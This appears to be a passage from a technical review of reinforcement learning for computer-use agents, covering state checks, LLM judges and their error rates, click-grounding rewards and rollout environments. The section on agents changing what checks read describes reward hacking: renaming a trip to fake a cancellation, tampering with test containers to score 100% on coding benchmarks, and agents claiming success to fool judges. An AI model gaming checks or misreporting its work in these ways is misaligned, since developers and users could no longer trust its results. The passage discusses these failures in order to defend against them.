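The state check is the only source that reliably catches the false report. It misses the membership because its designer didn't think to include the user's payments. It also doesn't check how the agent reached the final state. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out this limitation in OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks. If the agent should have asked the user before cancelling, only a source with access to the conversation can check whether it did.

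### Are interfaces easier to check than text?

Hu and colleagues argue that interfaces suit reinforcement learning because their results are easier to verify than free text. People may disagree about which of two essays is better, but a program can check whether a page's address changed, a form contains the right date or a database recorded a payment. However, Chenchen Zhang writes in the survey of credit assignment that verifying intermediate steps is "rarely possible" for agents. A program can often check a line of algebra, but the value of a search query depends on what the search returns.

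Both are largely right, because Hu and colleagues are mainly discussing the end of a task, while Zhang is discussing the steps along the way. Hu and colleagues also compare interfaces with open-ended writing, whereas Zhang compares an agent's steps with those in a mathematical solution. A maths answer is also text, but it is at least as easy to check as a hotel booking.

Zhang's claim needs a qualification, because a program can often confirm that a step had its intended effect, such as putting "Porto" in the search box, but usually can't confirm that searching was a better move than scrolling through the list. Turn-Level Reward Design, a 2025 method that Zhang reviews, therefore uses a program to score turns with checkable outputs, such as database queries, and a language model to score planning and communication. Combining the two kinds of score worked better than using either alone.

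The claim about end states also has limits. The request "Find me a nice hotel", for example, has no single correct final state. On a live travel site, the developer can't read the database and has to rely on what the pages show. Hu and colleagues say that these signals are incomplete for ambiguous goals, personal preferences and safety constraints. Even where the evidence exists, someone has to write a program that reads it correctly.

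### How often the checking programs are wrong

Li and colleagues write in their survey of environments that methods for evaluating an environment's correctness are well established. Audits of popular benchmarks suggest that developers have not applied these methods thoroughly enough.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the first large comparison with human judgement. Experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks. Of the attempts that the benchmarks' own checks accepted, 83.8% had succeeded (precision), but the checks accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts (recall). In one case, a check rejected the correct answer, "Acadia National Park", when the agent gave it in a full sentence.

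Such errors can change which model looks better. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the experts found that GPT-4o solved 42.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The official checks put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, with 29.5% to GPT-4o's 25.6%.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of these verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was impossible, for instance because a website blocked automated visitors. Their figure looks far better than the one from *AgentRewardBench* because the two have different denominators. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, a check with the precision and recall above accepts 17 of the successes and three failures. It rejects the other 80 attempts, including 13 successes, so about 16% of its "fail" verdicts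 are wrong.

The type of check seems to affect how often a verdict is wrong. Dong and colleagues found that WebArena, which often matches strings of text, had wrongly failed five of 23 attempts. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 from WorkArena, which reads records in a business database. This suggests that checking state is more reliable than matching text, but the samples are small. A checker with a true error rate of 10% would have an 8% chance of showing no errors in 24 cases. OSWorld also checks the state of the machine, and it wrongly failed eight of 57 attempts, mostly because the agent had found a valid solution that the check's designer had not expected.

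Looking only at failures can't reveal undeserved passes. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for these by running deliberately wrong solutions through the official checks. They tested 146 tasks from τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and bank customers. For each task they ran the reference solution, an agent that did nothing, harmless variations, and near-misses that skipped a required step or got one detail wrong.

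| Result of the test on τ²-bench | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The check gave the right verdict on every solution | 89 |
| It rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| Doing nothing passed the database comparison | 24 |

In the last group, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, as can happen when the airline's rules forbid the change a customer wants. On 23 of these tasks the benchmark checked only the database, so an agent that never responded would get full marks. Distinguishing a correct refusal from inactivity requires checking the conversation as well.

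Wrongly rejecting a success and wrongly accepting a failure affect training differently. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and the check wrongly rejects one of them. GRPO then gives the three accepted attempts an advantage of +1.29 each and the rejected one −0.77, although it also succeeded. If such errors are random, they mostly add noise. If the check always rejects the same valid route, the agent learns to take another, which may do little harm. A check that always accepts the same wrong result is more dangerous, because training makes that result more common, and it may be easier to reach than the right one.

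### How often the judges are wrong

Many tasks have no checking program because writing one for each task takes too much work, so developers use trajectory judges instead. *AgentRewardBench* tested 12 of these judges in 2025. The most precise, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, meaning that about three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed. Its recall was 83.1%, and it recognised more successes than the official checks did.

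The judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one attempt, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed each time, but reported that it had applied it. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as successful. In another, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal, and the judge counted adding it to the cart as a purchase.

Newer judges are more accurate on ordinary attempts. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts across the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, all carefully labelled by humans. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard cases its accuracy fell to 69.7%, about what a judge would get by always answering "fail", since 70% of the hard cases were failures.

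The judges still tended to accept unfinished tasks, which accounted for two-thirds of their errors. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely much more on the agent's account than on the screen. This is worrying for training because the agent writes that account. A policy that learns to end every attempt with a confident claim of success could earn more reward without completing more tasks.

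Rerunning a judge on the same attempt changed 6–9% of verdicts. A majority vote of three strong judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

Longer tasks are even harder to judge. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing pairs of similar computer tasks, with a median length of 121 steps. They created failures by swapping the instructions within a pair, so that each recording showed competent work on slightly the wrong task. On the difficult subset, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, accepted 71.8% of the valid recordings and rejected 90.0% of the invalid ones, an average of 80.9%. Without the tools, its average was 68.6%. However, tools lowered a Qwen model's average from 77.6% to 70.4%. These near-misses are probably harder to spot than typical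 agent failures, such as crashing or repeating the same actions.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language-model judges of agent trajectories had a precision of 77–89% but a recall of only 35–65%. They accepted fewer failures than the 2025 judges but rejected many more successes. A developer therefore has to know both precision and recall before using a judge to train an agent.

### Side effects

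A state check usually misses side effects because it only covers the changes on its list. In the hotel example, buying the membership may even raise the agent's success rate. Suppose accepting the offer closes the pop-up at once, while the link for declining it is small and hard to find. Suppose also that attempts succeed 90% of the time when the agent accepts and 80% when it declines. If the agent does each half the time, the average is 85%, so accepting has an advantage of +0.05 and declining has an advantage of −0.05. Training will therefore make the purchase more common, even though nobody chose to reward it.

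Trajectory judges could catch this in principle, but side effects are among the things they detect worst. In *AgentRewardBench*, a judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of about 7% on side effects, so it raised roughly 13 false alarms for each real case. A penalty based on those flags would mostly punish harmless behaviour. The language-model judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* scored 27–34% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, although the test contained only 19 real cases. The same judges scored 84–90% at detecting when an agent was repeating itself.

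Side effects were also the type of failure that judges in *AgentHorizon* identified least often. In one 195-step recording, the person published notes about software changes that the instruction had not requested, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording. Judges probably make such mistakes partly because everything the user asked for is present and the extra action takes up only a few steps of a long record. They also have to work out what the user would not have wanted, which the instruction rarely states.

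A developer who controls the environment can do better by comparing the whole database before and after the attempt. The developer lists the permitted changes, such as the status of the Porto booking, the refund and the site's access logs, and any other change reduces the reward. This would catch the membership even if no one had predicted it. It would also penalise harmless changes the developer forgot to permit, and it can't catch effects outside the database, such as an email to the hotel.

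### When the agent can change what the check reads

In static generation, a model can exploit only the way a checker reads its text. For example, it might write several answers so that the checker might find the right one among them. An agent can also act on the files, tests or pages that determine its score. Suppose the reward depends on the word "cancelled" appearing next to "Porto" on the bookings page, and the site lets users rename their trips. The agent can earn the reward by renaming the trip "Porto (cancelled)". Checking the status field in the database instead would prevent this, but an agent that can write to the database could change the field directly, without the hotel learning of the cancellation.

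Daoan Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench) without solving any of the tasks. The benchmarks' official programs ran the tests inside a container (an isolated copy of a computer system) that the agent or its code could modify, and they accepted whatever results the tests produced. The exploit shows that the weakness existed, but not that ordinary agents had been using it.

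*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often models take such shortcuts when they have tools. Rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints instead of meeting them, especially on harder versions. R1-Zero learned its reasoning from reinforcement learning alone, but one model is too little evidence to conclude that this training caused its high rate.

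Exploits can also appear late. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games with planted loopholes and kept a memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to discover a loophole, and after using one they almost always did so again. The models' weights didn't change in this experiment, but training with GRPO would also reinforce the exploit. If one attempt in eight finds an exploit and the other seven fail without cheating, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65. The usual argument for dropping the KL penalty assumes an accurate checker, so it doesn't hold when the agent can tamper with the check.

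The main defence is to keep the check out of the agent's reach. For a coding task, the developer can run the original tests on a clean machine, after copying over only the files the agent was supposed to edit. For the hotel task, the developer can give the agent an ordinary customer's permissions and have the check read the database through a separate account.

Daoan Zhang and colleagues add a rule that a checking program with access to both the conversation and the database should rely on the database when the two disagree. In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity and record that it had done so. The team deleted the recording step from a successful attempt. A checking program written without the rule still accepted the attempt, because the customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation. A program written with the rule rejected the attempt because it checked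 for the database record, which was missing.

Isolation doesn't help if the tests themselves are weak. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in checking programs, cites an experiment in which an attacker looked for patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests. The attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Extra tests written by language models can instead reject the correct patch, as 61.9% of them did in the same experiment.

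### Combining rewards

Because each source misses something, developers increasingly combine them. They typically start with programs that need little compute, such as state checks, and use a trajectory judge for whatever the programs can't decide. The result depends on how developers combine the sources. The table uses the figures from *AgentRewardBench* for the official checks and the GPT-4o judge. It assumes that 30 of 100 attempts actually succeed and that the two sources make errors independently.

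| Rule for giving a reward | Successes rewarded (of 30) | Failures rewarded (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| The program accepts | 17 | 3 |
| The judge accepts | 25 | 11 |
| Both accept | 14 | 0–1 |
| Either accepts | 28 | 14 |

Requiring both sources nearly eliminates undeserved rewards but leaves more than half the successes unrewarded. That loss is acceptable on tasks the agent often solves, but on a task it solves once in 50 attempts, it may leave the agent nothing to learn from. Assuming that the two sources err independently is also optimistic, because training rewards the failures that get past both.

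Judges can also gather their own evidence. Hu and colleagues describe ProRe, in which the judge sends a second agent to inspect the live environment, much as a person might reopen the bookings list to check. In SmartSnap, the agent being trained must instead collect screenshots that prove its success, so a smaller judge can evaluate a few images rather than the whole record. This takes less computation, but the agent chooses the evidence, which could bring back the problem of misleading narratives. ProRe avoids that problem but needs extra time in the environment.

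Good judges are expensive to use at scale. Sun and colleagues estimate that judging their 1,019 attempts once with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $100, or ten cents per verdict. At that price, a training run with a million attempts would cost almost $100,000 for verdicts alone, which a large company could afford but most university groups could not. The team therefore trained smaller open judges on about 100,000 verdicts on which several strong judges agreed. The larger one reached 85.6% on the full set and 62.7% on the hard cases, and the team estimates that its judges cost 30 to 60 times less than the frontier models. Selecting verdicts by agreement removes many random errors, but not mistakes that all the strong judges share.

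A judge's measured error rate can also become outdated during training. A judge that is right about 90% of the current policy's attempts may do much worse once the policy has learned what the judge accepts. For this reason, WebRL, a method for training web agents, keeps training its reward model on the current policy's attempts. Hu and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to keep judges reliable during prolonged training.

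## Seeing a screen instead of reading text

A trajectory judge can accept a false report of success even when one of its screenshots shows the error message. An agent that works from screenshots can miss the same message, and its job is harder than the judge's because it must also work out exactly where to click.

### What an image changes

A program could give a text-based agent a numbered list of the buttons on the page of hotel bookings, and the agent could reply "click 14". An agent that receives the page as an image has to find the right button and give its coordinates, a skill called grounding.

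An agent that clicks by giving coordinates has little room for error. The models trained in *VISTA* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) give positions on a grid from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. On a screen 5,120 pixels wide, one grid unit covers about five pixels, so an icon 20 pixels wide spans only about four units. A click three units off can open the wrong menu and leave the agent on an unexpected page, whereas a slightly wrong word rarely ruins a written answer.

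Most of what is on a screen is also irrelevant to the task. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?*, built a dataset of about 26,000 examples, averaging 60 marked elements each. GPT-4o selected fewer than 4% of these as useful for the instruction.

A screenshot may not show the whole page. If the Porto booking is below the visible part, the agent has to scroll to learn that it exists. This kind of hidden state comes from the screenshot, unlike the website's database, which no agent can see.

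Screenshots also take up a lot of context. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, turns each 28-by-28-pixel square into one token. A 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screenshot therefore takes about 2,700 tokens, and 50 of them take about 135,000. Developers can shrink the images or keep only the latest few, but an agent that no longer has the screenshot of the bookings list can't check which row it clicked.

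### Screenshots and page structure

Many interfaces also have a text description. The document object model (DOM) is a browser's internal outline of a web page, with every heading, link and button. An accessibility tree is a simpler outline that browsers and operating systems provide for screen readers. Hu and colleagues count both as possible observations for a GUI agent, along with screenshots and text that software extracts from screenshots.

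| | Screenshot | DOM or accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent picks a target | Coordinates | The element's name or number |
| Content below the window | Missing until the agent scrolls | Often included |
| Colours, layout and pictures | Visible | Mostly missing |
| Where it works | Anything that appears on a screen | Only programs that provide a usable outline |
| Common problem | Small errors in position | Missing labels and very long outlines |

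For the hotel task, the outline would remove the need for grounding and might list the Porto booking before the agent scrolls. But it may leave out that a button is grey or a warning is red, which the screenshot would show.

Hu and colleagues favour vision mainly because it works with more programs. They write that 60–80% of enterprise workflows are available only through graphical interfaces, but this estimate comes from a 2018 article on office automation and may no longer be accurate. They accept that images need more computation and give less definite feedback than text.

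Developers can also combine the two. Li, Guo and colleagues built their dataset using OmniParser, a program that finds and marks the elements in each screenshot. An agent with such marks can choose an element instead of a coordinate, even in a program with no accessibility tree, but it can't choose a button that the marking software missed.

### Rewarding a click inside the box

Grounding suits RLVR because a program can check the answer. Each training example has a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the correct target. If the box runs from $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_2,y_2)$, the standard reward for a click at $(x,y)$ is

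$$R_{\text{box}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1\le x\le x_2 \text{ and } y_1\le y\le y_2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In *UI-R1*, Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025) added a point for choosing the right type of action, such as a click or scroll, and another for the right format. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with GRPO on only 136 examples, all from phones and too hard for the untrained model. Accuracy on ScreenSpot, a test of ordinary phone, web and desktop screens, rose from 65.0% to 83.3%.

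Most of the training examples came from the phone part of ScreenSpot, so the phone results are not a fair test. But the model also improved on websites and desktop programs, which it had not trained on. Its accuracy on website icons rose from 43.2% to 73.3%.

ScreenSpot-Pro is harder because it uses professional software at high resolution. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score there only from 11.8% to 17.8%. SFT on 500 phone examples lowered it to 10.8%, although it had raised the ScreenSpot average to 75.7%. Here again, reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT, although the two runs used different examples.

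*GUI-R1* (2025) describes a similar method with one set of actions for all platforms. Training raised its 3-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 14.1% to 28.6%, and its 7-billion-parameter model reached 31.3%. *Bel* (2026) reran these models and got almost the same figures.

*Bel* also points out a flaw in the test script. The script shrinks the 81 largest screenshots before the model sees them, but compares the model's answer with the target's position in the original image. The largest screenshot, 6,016 pixels wide, shrinks to about 79% of its width, so a target 5,000 pixels from the left appears at about 3,970, and a perfect click counts as a miss by more than 1,000 pixels. The flaw affects only 5% of the test, but how screenshots are prepared clearly affects scores. The same untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 11.8%, 14.1% or 16.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro depending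 on which paper reports it, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

### Rewards that fall with distance

With the in-box reward, a click one pixel outside the button scores the same as a click on the other side of the screen. If all eight attempts miss, GRPO makes no update, even if one attempt came very close.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replace the sharp edge with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. Their model predicts a whole box. The point reward depends on the distances $d_x$ and $d_y$ between the centre of that box and the centre of the target:

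$$R_{\text{point}}=\exp\left(-\frac12\left[\frac{d_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{d_y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

The widths of the curve, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, are half the target's width and height, so large buttons allow larger errors. A coverage reward measures how much the predicted and true boxes overlap when each is treated as a Gaussian. If the two boxes have the same size, it simplifies to

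$$R_{\text{cover}}=\exp\left(-\frac18\left[\frac{d_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{d_y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

The total reward is the sum of the two, with a maximum of 2. Li, Guo and colleagues use a simpler location reward, which is 1 minus the distance divided by the screen's diagonal.

Suppose the "Cancel" button is 80 pixels wide and 30 high, on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The model predicts a box of the right size and height on the page, but too far to the right:

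| Error | Result | In-box reward | GUI-G² reward | Distance over diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | Hit | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 pixels | Hit | 1 | 1.69 | 0.99 |
| 60 pixels | Near miss | 0 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 120 pixels | Miss | 0 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| 400 pixels | Far miss | 0 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

If four attempts miss by 60, 120, 120 and 400 pixels, they all get the same in-box reward, so GRPO has no learning signal. With the GUI-G² rewards, their advantages are about +1.62, −0.26, −0.26 and −1.11, so training moves the model toward the closest attempt.

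Tang and colleagues' reward is in practice almost zero for far misses, although they say it gives guidance everywhere on the screen. The diagonal formula does give different rewards to different far misses, but it gives a hit and a near miss almost the same reward. Graded rewards can also help when every attempt succeeds. *WinDOM* (2026) uses a Gaussian reward partly because clicks inside the box still earn different amounts, so the group produces an update.

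However, distance is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the Lisbon booking's "Cancel" button is 50 pixels above Porto's. A box on the Lisbon button earns 0.25 even though it could cancel the wrong booking, while a box on harmless empty space 400 pixels away earns nothing.

### How much the graded reward helps

Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on about 100,000 examples. On ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, the model scored 93.3% when trained with the full reward and 87.4% with the in-box reward. It scored 88.4% with a Gaussian reward given only for clicks inside the box, so most of the full reward's benefit came from rewarding near misses.

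The comparison probably overstates the benefit. In the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.8%, so training with the in-box reward apparently made it slightly worse, whereas other teams found that this reward helped a lot. The exact shape of the reward curve may not matter much. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-G² scored 47.5%, while SE-GUI, which uses ordinary distance, scored 47.3%.

Graded rewards had not replaced the simple in-box reward by late 2026. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) calls GRPO with the in-box reward the standard recipe. *BiGrounder* (2026) still gives 0.9 for a click inside the box and 0.1 for the right type of action, and it gives nothing for position if the type is wrong.

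*VISTA* also keeps the in-box reward but changes what GRPO compares. Qiu and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of groups in ordinary training contained both hits and misses. A model's answer is only a pair of numbers, and repeated attempts on the same image tend to be nearly identical.

The model receives eight different crops of the same screenshot, each containing the target. Suppose the target is at 500 on a horizontal grid from 0 to 1000, and two crops keep 90% of the width, starting at 20 and 80. The target is then at 533 in one crop and 467 in the other, so the model can't succeed by repeating the same coordinates. With these crops, about 20% of groups contained both hits and misses.

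The method also adds the centre of the true box as an extra answer for the model to imitate, but only if at least one of the model's own attempts succeeded. When every attempt misses, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero, so GRPO divides by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the added answer gets an enormous advantage. Without the condition, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell to 57.8%, below the 64.3% from crops alone.

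The table shows ScreenSpot-Pro scores for several of these projects:

| Method | Parameters | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1 | 3 billion | In-box | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| GUI-R1 | 3 billion | In-box | 14.1% | 28.6% |
| GUI-G² | 7 billion | Gaussian | 26.8% | 47.5% |
| VISTA on Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | In-box | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| VISTA on Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | In-box | 68.6% | 72.9% |

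Much of the progress came from newer starting models. Qwen3-VL scored higher before this training than GUI-G² did after it. Ordinary GRPO also produced most of VISTA's improvement, taking the 8-billion-parameter model to 63.4% and the largest to 71.7%. *GUI-C²* (2026), which kept the older 7-billion-parameter model, reached only 50.8%.

### Images without interaction

All these experiments are multimodal but static. In the usual tests, as *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes them, the model gets one short instruction and one screenshot, and succeeds if its click falls inside the box. Training works the same way, using stored screens (136 examples in UI-R1, 100,000 in GUI-G² and 120,000 in VISTA). In the terms of the earlier formulas, this is therefore a contextual bandit with an image in the prompt.

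The model in *Learn from Move* (2026) moves a cursor, gets a screenshot showing the cursor, and can correct the position before clicking. This takes several turns, but the page never changes. After reinforcement learning, the method averaged 67.37% over five grounding tests, compared with 66.72% for ordinary one-shot clicking. It did better on four tests and worse on the fifth. The small difference suggests that showing the model its cursor adds little when it can already roughly locate the target.

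Stored screens are safe and take few resources to use, but the developer has to decide in advance what counts as correct. If the agent could open the Porto booking through its name or its photograph, and the box marked as correct covers only the name, a click on the photograph earns zero. The boxes can also be wrong, and 11.3% of the original examples were relabeled for ScreenSpot-v2 because of misplaced boxes or ambiguous instructions. *Right Click, Wrong Box* instead grades a click by its effect, so different clicks with the same effect earn the same reward. This applies the principle behind state checks to a single step.

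A model can score high on grounding and still fail to finish tasks. VISTA's best model hits 95.8% of targets on ScreenSpot-v2. If every click in a task were that reliable and a miss ended the attempt, the model would get through 20 clicks only 42% of the time. Under the same assumptions, its 72.9% accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro would get it through ten clicks about 4% of the time. Real agents can often notice a miss and try again, but grounding tests don't measure that ability. Despite its name, OSWorld-G also tests whether a model can locate targets, unlike OSWorld, which tests whether an agent completes tasks.

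### Preferences about what is in a picture

Preference learning for vision-language models mostly deals with another perceptual error, hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't in the image. For example, a model may describe a kettle and a toaster when the photograph shows only a kettle, because kitchens often have both. A reward model given only the text can't detect this error, because the description is plausible.

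DPO needs only a small change to use images: both the policy and the reference policy see the image along with the text of the prompt. The rest of the loss stays the same. (The formula in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues omits one of the two logarithms. Wu and colleagues give the standard text version correctly.)

The main contribution is how the preference pairs are made. POVID, one of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues review, starts with a correct answer and has GPT-4V add false details to make the rejected one. For the kitchen photograph, the preferred response could mention the kettle, and the rejected response could add the toaster. No one has to label the pair, because the rejected response is the one with the added details. In another method, people correct the false parts of a response, so training can focus on those parts instead of weighting every word equally.

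Human judgements are expensive. One project in the survey needed 58 annotators and experts for two months. A cheaper reward uses CLIP, a model that represents images and sentences as lists of numbers and gives matching pairs a high similarity. The reward is 50 times the similarity, minus 10, so a similarity of 0.2 earns 0 and one of 0.3 earns 5. Because CLIP scores the whole sentence, the score may not fall much when the sentence mentions one object that isn't in the image, such as a toaster. Training on pairs of sentences that differ only in that detail is probably a better way to teach the model to leave it out.

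If GPT-4V adds invented details in a recognisable style, the model can learn to avoid that style without looking at the picture. A better test would pair the same sentence with two photographs, one with a toaster and one without.

DPO's problem with luck doesn't arise here, because the photograph stays the same while the model writes. The training could also help an agent that has to report a page's contents. But it doesn't teach the agent to scroll down when the relevant part is out of view, because the model receives all the evidence at the start.

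### VisGym: many turns with images

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that involve both images and interaction. Its 17 environments include jigsaws, sliding blocks, counting objects in photographs, mazes, rotating objects to match a target, and moving a simulated robot arm. At each turn the model sees an image and calls a function, such as one that swaps two jigsaw pieces. It also receives a short text message, such as a notice that a move was invalid. The attempt ends when the model calls "stop" or runs out of steps, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

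The team tested 12 models, with 70 attempts per task at each level of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 46.6% on the easy versions and 26.0% on the hard ones. Several models succeeded mostly in attempts of three to five steps. These models date from 2025, so we can infer little from their scores about what the best models can do in late 2026. The controlled comparisons, which used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, are more useful because they change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same.

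One comparison used versions of four puzzles drawn with text characters instead of images. GPT-5 succeeded three to four times as often on most of the text versions, which suggests that it could solve the puzzles but had trouble seeing them. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on two, while the open models did badly with both formats. On an equation made of matchsticks, every model did better with the image, probably because the text version distorted the shapes. Text helps when it represents the state clearly, as an accessibility tree does if its labels are good.

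Wang and colleagues also varied how many turns the model could see. On average, performance improved up to about four turns but fell with the full history, apparently because the models couldn't ignore old images well enough. The best length depended on the task. GPT-5 benefited from a long history when it had to learn how far each command would turn a matchstick, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at sliding blocks as its history grew. Dropping old screenshots can therefore improve performance, but a fixed limit may remove screenshots the agent needs.

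Removing the text messages lowered the average performance of all four models. The models often couldn't tell from the images alone that a move had failed, such as when the agent walked into a wall. This matters for GUI agents because when a click fails on a website, the only sign may be that the page doesn't change.

Showing the finished picture at the start usually helped a lot, but on two tasks it made GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro perform worse because they stopped too early. When asked whether the starting and finished images looked exactly the same, Gemini wrongly answered yes for 80% of 100 pairs from one of these tasks and 57% of 100 pairs from the other. An agent with this weakness could stop before a computer task is done because it mistakes the current page for the finished one.

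### Does text-only training carry over?

*X-Reasoner* (2025) provides some evidence that text-only training can help interactive multimodal agents. The model's post-training used only general text, but it improved on benchmarks with images, including medical ones, and outperformed earlier models trained on images from the relevant field. More text-only training on medicine improved its medical results further.

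The model could already interpret images before this training. Training on text can't teach it what a toaster looks like, but can improve what it does after recognising one. Many questions about a chart or an X-ray need several steps of reasoning, so better reasoning can raise the score even if perception stays the same. These tests measure question answering, so they don't show whether text-only training makes the model better at clicking.

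Experiments suggest that written reasoning may not help a model locate items on a screen. Tang and colleagues trained one version of their model to reason before giving a position and another to answer directly. The reasoning version scored 88.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 and the direct one 93.3%. Lu and colleagues' results on the same test were less clear. Long reasoning scored at most 85.7% and direct answers 86.4%, but a version trained to reason briefly scored 87.3%. Their best version, at 89.5%, was trained first to reason briefly and then to answer directly. Before training, however, asking their model to reason had improved its accuracy by about six points. Both teams trained on screenshots, so their experiments tested whether reasoning helps with grounding, not whether text-only training damages perception. Still, longer reasoning is one of the main effects of text-only RLVR, and it seems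 to be of little use for finding a button.

VisGym gives some evidence about which abilities carry over. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, training its vision part, its language part, or both. Most tasks benefited from training both, but the language part usually contributed more, especially when the model couldn't see the whole state. An agent has to remember what it has seen and work out what its actions did, and practice with text could plausibly help with that. The demonstrations contained images, though, so this isn't a direct test of transfer either.

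Even grounding depends heavily on the language part of the model. Qiu and colleagues froze the image-processing part of their model, so all of VISTA's improvement came from changes elsewhere in the network. The model apparently already had much of the visual information it needed and learned to turn it into better coordinates. It learned this from screenshots with marked targets, which maths problems can't replace.

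## Collecting experience from environments

An agent that operates a website needs a fresh copy of the site for each attempt, whereas a developer can reuse a maths problem or a stored screenshot as often as necessary.

Environments are also slow. Hu and colleagues put a step in a graphical interface at 0.5 to 2 seconds, because the page has to load and appear. DeepSeek-R1's training used 512 answers per update. If each were a 50-step computer task at one second per step, running them one after another would take about seven hours. With 512 copies running at once, as in Alibaba's MAI-UI project, they would take 50 seconds, plus the time the model needs to generate its actions. Parallel copies therefore solve much of the speed problem for developers who can afford them.

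Other problems arise because companies redesign their sites and show different versions to different visitors, and because some actions, such as a purchase, can't be undone. If a machine crashes during a rollout, the developer has to restore the agent's text and the environment to the same point. Otherwise the agent's history may include cancelling a booking that is still active in the restored environment. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes tools for such problems. Belayer restores the environment together with the matching part of the agent's history, and Weblica stores a website's responses and replays them.

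### Offline, online and hybrid training

Hu and colleagues divide training into offline, online and hybrid, according to how the agent interacts with its environment while it learns. Offline training uses only recordings. In online training, the current policy acts in a live environment and learns from the results. Hybrid training combines the two, usually by starting offline and finishing online. The hybrid category also includes "semi-online" methods, which simulate interaction using recorded data.

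Whether training is online or offline doesn't depend on the algorithm. UI-R1 uses GRPO and samples fresh answers from the current policy, but it is offline because its clicks are never carried out in an environment. Offline is therefore different from off-policy, which means that the training text came from something other than the current policy.

Hu and colleagues recommend offline training for risky or irreversible tasks, online training for environments that developers can reset, and hybrid training for environments that are expensive or change often. If a program has a good command line or programming interface, they generally recommend that the agent use it instead of the screen.

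### Why imitation drifts

The simplest offline method is to imitate recorded trajectories with SFT. Suppose the resulting agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations like those in the recordings. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, it averages 0.1 mistakes in a 10-step task and 0.5 in a 50-step task.

Now suppose that the first mistake takes it to a page unlike any in the recordings, and that it gets every later step wrong too. With an error rate of $\epsilon$, the chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$. The expected number of wrong steps in a task of $H$ steps is therefore

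$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big]\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\epsilon H^2$$

where the approximation holds while $\epsilon H$ is small. The exact sum is 0.53 for ten steps and 10.9 for 50, so a task five times as long has about 20 times as many wrong steps. A longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong and more steps to lose afterwards. Hu and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues for the general result that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon.

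The square is a worst case. An agent that can press the back button may lose only a step or two. A model writing a maths solution can also make further errors after a mistake, but the problem is still in its prompt, so it can start again. An agent that has deleted the wrong file may be unable to recover it.

### Three training loops

Recordings that include mistakes can help, provided that the training method can tell good actions from bad ones. Android in the Wild, a collection of 715,000 recorded phone trajectories, contains mis-taps and failed swipes. Digi-Q, an offline method that Hu and colleagues review, learns from this kind of data in three steps:

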